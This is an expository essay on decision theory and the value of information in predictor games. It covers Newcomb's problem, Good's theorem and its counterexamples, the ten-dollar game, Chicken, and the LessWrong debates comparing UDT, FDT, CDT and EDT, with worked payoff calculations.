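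The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose that both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection in an earlier simulation, and that they care only about the result of the real game. A player who has seen nothing but cooperation considers defecting. With probability $1-p$ this is the real game, and defecting earns 3. With probability $p$ it is a simulation, so the players outside it see the defection and defect too, and the real payoff is 1. On average, defecting earns

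$$3(1-p)+p=3-2p,$$

while cooperating earns 2, so cooperation is better if $p$ is above one half. Neither player predicts better than the other here, and both get 2 instead of the 1 they would get from defecting. By the folk theorem, the same arrangement can also sustain much less attractive outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what they could have guaranteed for themselves.

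## Whether a predictor's knowledge is an asset

Drescher's agent leaves with $1,000 because it can simulate the predictor, while a slower agent could have had $1,000,000. In the number-guessing game, being able to simulate the other player is worth up to $1.80 a round. The value of information is the expected payoff with a piece of knowledge minus the expected payoff without it. This value is negative for Drescher's agent, which is odd because someone who learns a fact could presumably act as if they hadn't. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem based on this idea in 1967, but predictor games violate one of its assumptions.

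### Good's theorem

Suppose that an agent has to choose an action and can first learn the answer to some question for free. According to Good's theorem, learning the answer never lowers the expected payoff of a lone agent that updates on what it learns and then maximises expected utility. Write $P(h)$ for the probability of state $h$, $P(h\mid p)$ for its probability after the agent learns answer $p$, and $u(a,h)$ for the payoff of action $a$ in that state. Then

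$$\sum_{p}P(p)\,\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid p)\,u(a,h)\;\geq\;\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h)\,u(a,h).$$

On the right, the agent picks one action without knowing the answer. On the left, it picks the best action for each answer separately. It could still pick the same action every time, so the left side can't be smaller. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation. A government that may set a different tax regime in each state can raise at least as much total income as one that has to choose a single regime for the whole country.

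They also give the example of a $1 bet at even odds on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose the horse has a 50% chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse wins 70% of the time after such a forecast and 30% of the time otherwise. An agent that bets only when the tip is favourable expects to make

$$0.5\times(0.7\times\$1-0.3\times\$1)=\$0.20,$$

so the tip is worth 20 cents.

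Good's argument had forerunners. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds one in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note.

The proof assumes that making the observation doesn't affect whatever determines an action's success. This holds for someone betting on a horse, since listening to a tipster doesn't make the horse run faster. It can fail with a predictor, which may fill a box differently for an agent that is going to look inside.

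Schwarz uses this in one of the examples in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The agent faces Newcomb's problem and may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor knew about this offer and took the agent's response into account. The next table gives the payoffs if the predictor is always right.

| Agent follows | Payoff without looking | Payoff after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
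| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$999,000 |
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

A follower of EDT one-boxes if she hasn't looked. If she looks, she takes both boxes whatever she sees, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. If she is nearly certain that she will one-box without looking, she is also nearly certain that the box is full. Good's formula uses the same probabilities whether she looks or not, so it puts the expected payoff of looking at almost $1,001,000, but the real payoff is $1,000. A UDT agent can look safely, since its policy is to one-box whatever it sees. It loses the million only if it calculates the contents, as in Drescher's problem.

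Wheeler describes the usual defence of the theorem, which is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. One could say that looking into the box costs $999,000. The theorem then holds, but it is useless for deciding whether to look, because the agent first has to work out how the predictor will respond.

### When others know what you know

Economists have long known that information can do harm when several people are involved. According to Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003), Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that better public information can make people worse off. Suppose two farmers each have a harvest worth $10,000, and exactly one harvest will fail, with equal odds for each. If they insure each other by agreeing to share, each has $5,000 for certain. But if, before they agree, a forecast reveals whose harvest will fail, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the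 forecast, each farmer then faces an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, which is worse than a certain $5,000 for anyone who dislikes risk.

In that example both farmers learn the same thing. Information that only one player receives can also lower that player's payoff, because the others may change what they do. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* connects this to Good's assumption that the states of the world stay the same whatever the player does. A competitor is part of the environment and may behave differently because someone has investigated another part of it, in which case the assumption fails.

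Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that economists reach this result by comparing the equilibria of two different games, one in which the player is uninformed and one in which the player is informed. He argues that both situations should instead be parts of one larger game with incomplete information. He proves that a player whose information improves, while everyone else's stays the same, cannot then be worse off in equilibrium.

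The ten-dollar game helps explain why. If the human doesn't know whether the agent can simulate her, she has to write the same number either way. An agent that can simulate her could still write whatever it would have written otherwise, or something better, so the ability can't make it worse off. This is Good's theorem again, with her number as the state of the world.

She may write a different number if she comes to think the agent is more likely to be able to simulate her. The agent can then lose money because of her belief rather than its ability. It still has to count this loss when it decides whether to acquire an ability it can't hide, so Neyman's result doesn't show that becoming a better predictor is always wise.

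### The ten-dollar game under different beliefs

None of these papers works through the ten-dollar game, but the amounts follow from its rules. The baseline in the table is an even split. The table is also based on the assumption that a human who believes the agent can simulate her expects it to concede, unless she knows it refuses high demands.

| Can the agent simulate her? | What the human believes | Human writes | Agent writes | Agent's payoff | Change |
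|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | It can't | 5 | 5 | $5 | baseline |
| Yes | It can't | 5 | 5 | $5 | $0 |
| Yes | It can, and will concede | 9 | 1 | $1 | −$4 |
| Yes | It can, but refuses demands above $5 | 5 | 5 | $5 | $0 |
| No | It can, and will concede | 9 | 5 | $0 | −$5 |

A secret ability to simulate the human doesn't lose the agent money, and it earns the agent more if she is less predictable than in the table. Suppose she writes 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. Without simulating her, the agent does best by writing 4, which earns $4 whatever she writes. If it can simulate her, it writes 6, 5 or 4 to match and earns $5 on average, so secret simulation is worth $1 here. The human loses nothing, because she receives the number she wrote in either case.

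In the last row, the human has heard a false rumour that the agent can simulate her, so she writes 9. The agent doesn't know about the rumour and writes 5. Her belief alone costs the agent $5. If the belief is true, the agent foresees the 9 and gets $1 instead of nothing. The $4 loss in the third row therefore combines a $5 loss from her belief with a $1 gain from the agent's knowledge.

These figures depend on how much the agent was getting before the human learned of its ability. The game has many equilibria, and an agent that was getting $9 would lose $8, while one that was already getting only $1 would lose nothing.

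It also matters who passes the information on. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. The maven can influence the outcome by choosing what to tell the players, and Kamien and colleagues measure the value of the information by the extent of that influence.

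Suppose a maven can predict both numbers in the ten-dollar game. If the maven promises to tell the agent what the human will write, and the human knows this, the human can write 9. If the maven instead promises to tell the human what the agent will write, and the agent knows this, the agent can write 9. Compared with an even split, each player would therefore pay up to $4 to have the *other* player informed.

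### Commitment without a predictor

The human would also get $9 if she showed the agent her number and left the room. One participant in the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this explains the result, since any believable commitment is powerful in a negotiation, and that there are easier ways to show this than inventing perfect predictors. The agent can do the same. If it shows her a 9 and leaves, she has to write 1, however well it could have simulated her.

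Someone else objected that the human hasn't committed herself to anything, since writing down a number is just a move in the game. The answer was that her reasoning has the same effect as a commitment because it lets the agent rule out the other numbers. The economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out that players often gain by visibly giving up options that gave the other side a reason to do something harmful. A known ability to predict can be a disadvantage in the same way that a known extra option can.

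Commitment does seem to explain where the human's extra money comes from. But the agent's ability to simulate her explains why she can commit so easily. Normally she would have to get a message to the agent and make it believe her, and the agent could refuse to listen. An agent that always simulates her will learn whatever number she settles on and have no reason to doubt it. If it could prove that it had switched its simulation off, she would have to send the message herself or go back to guessing what it will write.

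### Two correct forecasts

The human correctly foresees that the agent will write 1, so it may seem wrong to call the agent the better predictor. One participant asked why the method of prediction should matter if both sides are always right. Gram_Stone answered that the human reasons about how a program must work, while the agent in effect runs the program. Slepnev added that the two provably behave differently. Neither answer quite explains why the human's way of predicting leads to a higher payoff.

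This is because she knows the agent's *rule*, so she can compare its replies to different demands and make the demand that gets the reply she likes best. The agent knows only the number she has written, which doesn't help it make her write a different one.

The objection is partly right, because an agent that knew how her number depends on its policy could make the same sort of comparison and choose to refuse high demands. The agent in this game has far more computing power and can predict her exact move, but that knowledge doesn't earn it money.

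The participant who raised the objection suggested a test in which the agent's choice is partly random, so that the human can no longer predict it. This works like the partial refusal described earlier. If the agent gives in to a demand for $9 only 55% of the time, the human does better to write 5. The agent still predicts her as accurately as before, so the change in her behaviour comes entirely from the agent's rule. Gram_Stone replied that an agent that randomised in this way would no longer be following UDT. That is true without logical updatelessness, since the agent would sometimes turn down a dollar that it could prove was available.

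### Having knowledge and using it

An agent could know that the human has written 9 and write 5 anyway. On this view, knowledge does no harm until the agent acts on it. Good's theorem doesn't distinguish between having knowledge and acting on it, because it assumes that an agent that learns something will maximise expected utility with its new beliefs.

Ahmed and Salow separate the two with a clock that has one hand and no markings. The hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and someone who looks at it can only tell its position to within one place. If it points to 53, they learn only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so "even" looks like a good bet, although the true number is odd. When the true number is even, "odd" looks like a good bet. Suppose a bet on either side costs 60 cents and pays $1. Someone who doesn't look will decline both bets,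 while someone who looks will always buy the losing one.

One can deny that people learn this way. For instance, if they could tell exactly what the glance had taught them, they could work out that the number must be 53. Ahmed and Salow think their description is at least plausible, and conclude that "look before you leap" is not quite the right advice. They propose a weaker principle, *Conditionality*, under which an agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely.

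Suppose the agent can bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain. The agent then has four options:

- bet on heads whether or not it rains
- bet on tails whether or not it rains
- bet on heads if it rains and on tails otherwise
- bet on tails if it rains and on heads otherwise.

The list includes the two original bets, so its best option is at least as good as the better of those. The agent doesn't have to learn anything, since it could have a computer check the weather and place the bet.

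These options are policies. The view that knowledge is harmful only when it is used is correct for an agent that can choose a policy and keep to it, like the UDT agent that looks into Newcomb's opaque box.

Ignoring knowledge isn't always possible, though. In another of Schwarz's counterexamples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a man would take with no evidence about either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone then offers the man a note that says where the dollar is and is 90% likely to be right. He gets $1 for certain if he doesn't read the note, but expects only 90 cents if he reads and follows it. He might try to read it and still take the box he would have taken without it, but he may not know which box that is.

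In the ten-dollar game, the agent can easily write 5 whatever it knows, but it gains from ignoring its forecast only if it convinces the human that it will do so. Conditionality applies only if adding an option has no downside, and here it may have one. If the agent could only write 5, the human would write 5 too. Once the agent can also write 10 minus her number, she may write 9, expecting it to do so.

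One way to do this is to change what the agent wants. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that a blackmail victim with enough pride would rather expose the blackmailer than pay, and would be perfectly rational to do so. Pride could also protect the agent in the ten-dollar game. If the agent dislikes being exploited as much as it would dislike losing $2, then accepting $1 from a human who demands $9 is worse for it than getting nothing. To deter a demand for $6, which would leave it with $4, it has to dislike being exploited more than it would dislike losing $4. If the human knows about this pride, she has no reason to ask for more than half, even when the agent uses all its knowledge and follows CDT.

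### Problems that reward a way of thinking

Suppose two agents both one-box in Drescher's problem, one after a short argument that the predictor can follow and the other only after a calculation too long for the predictor. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't find a proof that the agent will one-box, the first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, although they made the same choice. Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether such a problem is fair.

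In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) offers a way to make the question precise. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent has actually done. Followers of CDT do as well as anyone can in such problems. In a *decision-determined* problem, the payoff may also depend on the sort of choice the agent makes at some point in the problem, even if someone else responds to that choice before the agent makes it. The payoff cannot depend on anything else about the agent, such as its genes or its algorithm. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the predictor responds only to whether the agent is someone who one-boxes.

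Past results alone can't show whether a problem is decision-determined. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. These results don't show that A is better for everyone, because B might leave people with a different gene ill for only a day, and perhaps nobody with that gene has tried it yet. The outcome would then depend on the person's genes as well as on the choice.

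Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out the expected payoff of each sort of choice and makes the choice with the highest. No agent can systematically do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems, as long as she knows how they work. This guarantee does not apply to the version of Drescher's problem with two one-boxers, because one-boxing has no single payoff there.

This is a reason not to blame the one-boxer who was too hard to predict. It doesn't excuse the agent in LaVictoire's failing case, because that predictor finds a proof of what the agent will do. The agent gets $1,000 because it two-boxes, just as it would in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A predictable one-boxer would have received the million.

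It is also not arbitrary for payoffs to depend on how readable someone is. Yudkowsky discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man stranded in the desert promises to reward a passing driver for taking him home. Once he is home, he will have no reason to pay. The driver can tell whether he means it. She is selfish and the journey would cost her $20, so she will take him only if she expects to get, say, $100. She cares only about whether he will pay, not how he makes decisions. But if his honesty followed from an argument too long for her to understand, she would leave him there.

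The human in Soares and Fallenstein's game, by contrast, responds only to the agent's reputation, which plays the same part as the gene in the vaccine example. It is unfair to conclude that UDT chooses badly just because an agent with a different reputation would have earned more.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of UDT, and claim that it does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. Schwarz doubts that anyone can define a fair problem without favouring one theory. A defender of CDT can reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

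How well a theory's followers do also depends on which outcomes one counts. In the blackmail case, followers of CDT do better once a threat has arrived, but known followers of FDT receive fewer threats. An engineer designing a successful agent would have to consider both effects, and the better design would depend on the environment. For example, the engineer should not build a follower of FDT for an environment where someone set out to give such agents only bad options.

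A commenter replied that no decision theory can protect its followers from being punished for following it, so this shouldn't count against FDT. Schwarz prefers to test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, but admits he can't prove it's the right test.

The value of a predictor's knowledge depends on the same choice of standard. If one takes the human's number as given, as Schwarz would, being able to predict it never hurts the agent. But this ability costs the agent $4 if one also counts how the human's awareness of it affects the number she writes.

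### The stupid winner

Wei Dai was more concerned with whether it is wise to become a sophisticated agent at all than with whether the games are fair. In the 2009 discussion that led to his Prisoner's Dilemma with a fast player, he argued that an agent with an advanced decision theory might want to turn itself into a CDT agent before a game begins. It could then pass for an agent that had always followed CDT, and opponents that adapt to such agents would adapt to it too. Simple agents can benefit in this way from being known as simple, as the human who demands $9 does.

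Yudkowsky replied that this amounts to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent is sometimes a piece of cardboard with "D", for "defect", written on it. If such opponents are rare, sophisticated players may keep cooperating, and the cardboard then gets the highest score. That doesn't make it smarter than they are, and it can't adapt to a more complicated game.

He admitted that this argument needs care. A piece of cardboard that says "take only the opaque box" does better in Newcomb's problem than a follower of CDT, so one can't dismiss players just for being simple. In his view, it matters who wrote on the cardboard. Someone who writes "D" because they expect others to cooperate has already reasoned about those others, so they can no longer claim that their move comes first and that everyone else has to take it as given. Nesov added that if clever agents often pretend to be simple, others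 will stop making allowances for agents that look simple.

Dai was not convinced, and asked whether it was better for an agent to be content with its decision theory or to win. Years later he described a version in which nobody chooses to be simple. In a population of agents that follow UDT or a similar theory, a random mutation turns one into a follower of CDT. Everyone knows that one agent has mutated, but not which. When two agents meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the others still cooperate, since they are probably facing one of their own kind, so the mutant gets more than anyone else by defecting.

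Unlike the human in the ten-dollar game, who benefits from being recognised, this mutant benefits from being hidden in a crowd. But nobody wrote on this piece of cardboard, so Yudkowsky's question about its author doesn't arise. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose a share $s$ of a large population defects and nobody can tell who they are. A cooperator earns an average of $2(1-s)$ and a defector $3-2s$, so at 10% defectors they average 1.8 and 2.8. If the cooperators all switched to defection, they would each earn 1, so they do better to keep cooperating as long as $s$ is below one half. Dai regards the problem as unsolved and says Yudkowsky also came to think it might be a real one.

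A related dispute is over whether a simple player can be said to win. One commenter on Gram_Stone's post said that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another replied that the rock's advantage comes from having nothing to lose, not from stupidity, and that it can't win anything because it has no preferences. Otherwise, the second commenter argued, gravity would win whenever somebody decides not to jump off a roof.

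That seems right about rocks, but a driver who has bad judgement, reacts slowly, or panics and can't turn the wheel does have preferences. Such a driver would rather not crash, and gains if the other driver sees the problem in time and swerves.

An inability to swerve is useful only if most other drivers can. Suppose that a share $s$ of drivers never swerve and the rest are copies of the formal UDT agent described earlier, which swerves for the first group and also when it meets a copy of itself. With Brams's ranks as payoffs and random pairing, the two kinds of driver earn average payoffs of

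$$\text{never swerve: }4(1-s)+s=4-3s,\qquad\text{UDT: }3(1-s)+2s=3-s.$$

The drivers who never swerve do better than the UDT agents if they make up less than half of the population. When they are 10% of it, they average 3.7 and the UDT agents average 2.9. When they are 80%, they crash into each other so often that they average 1.6, while the UDT agents average 2.2. This fits Slepnev's view that no player is best against all others. The UDT agents have the same ability to predict in both populations, and whether they are better off with it depends on how many of the other drivers lack it.
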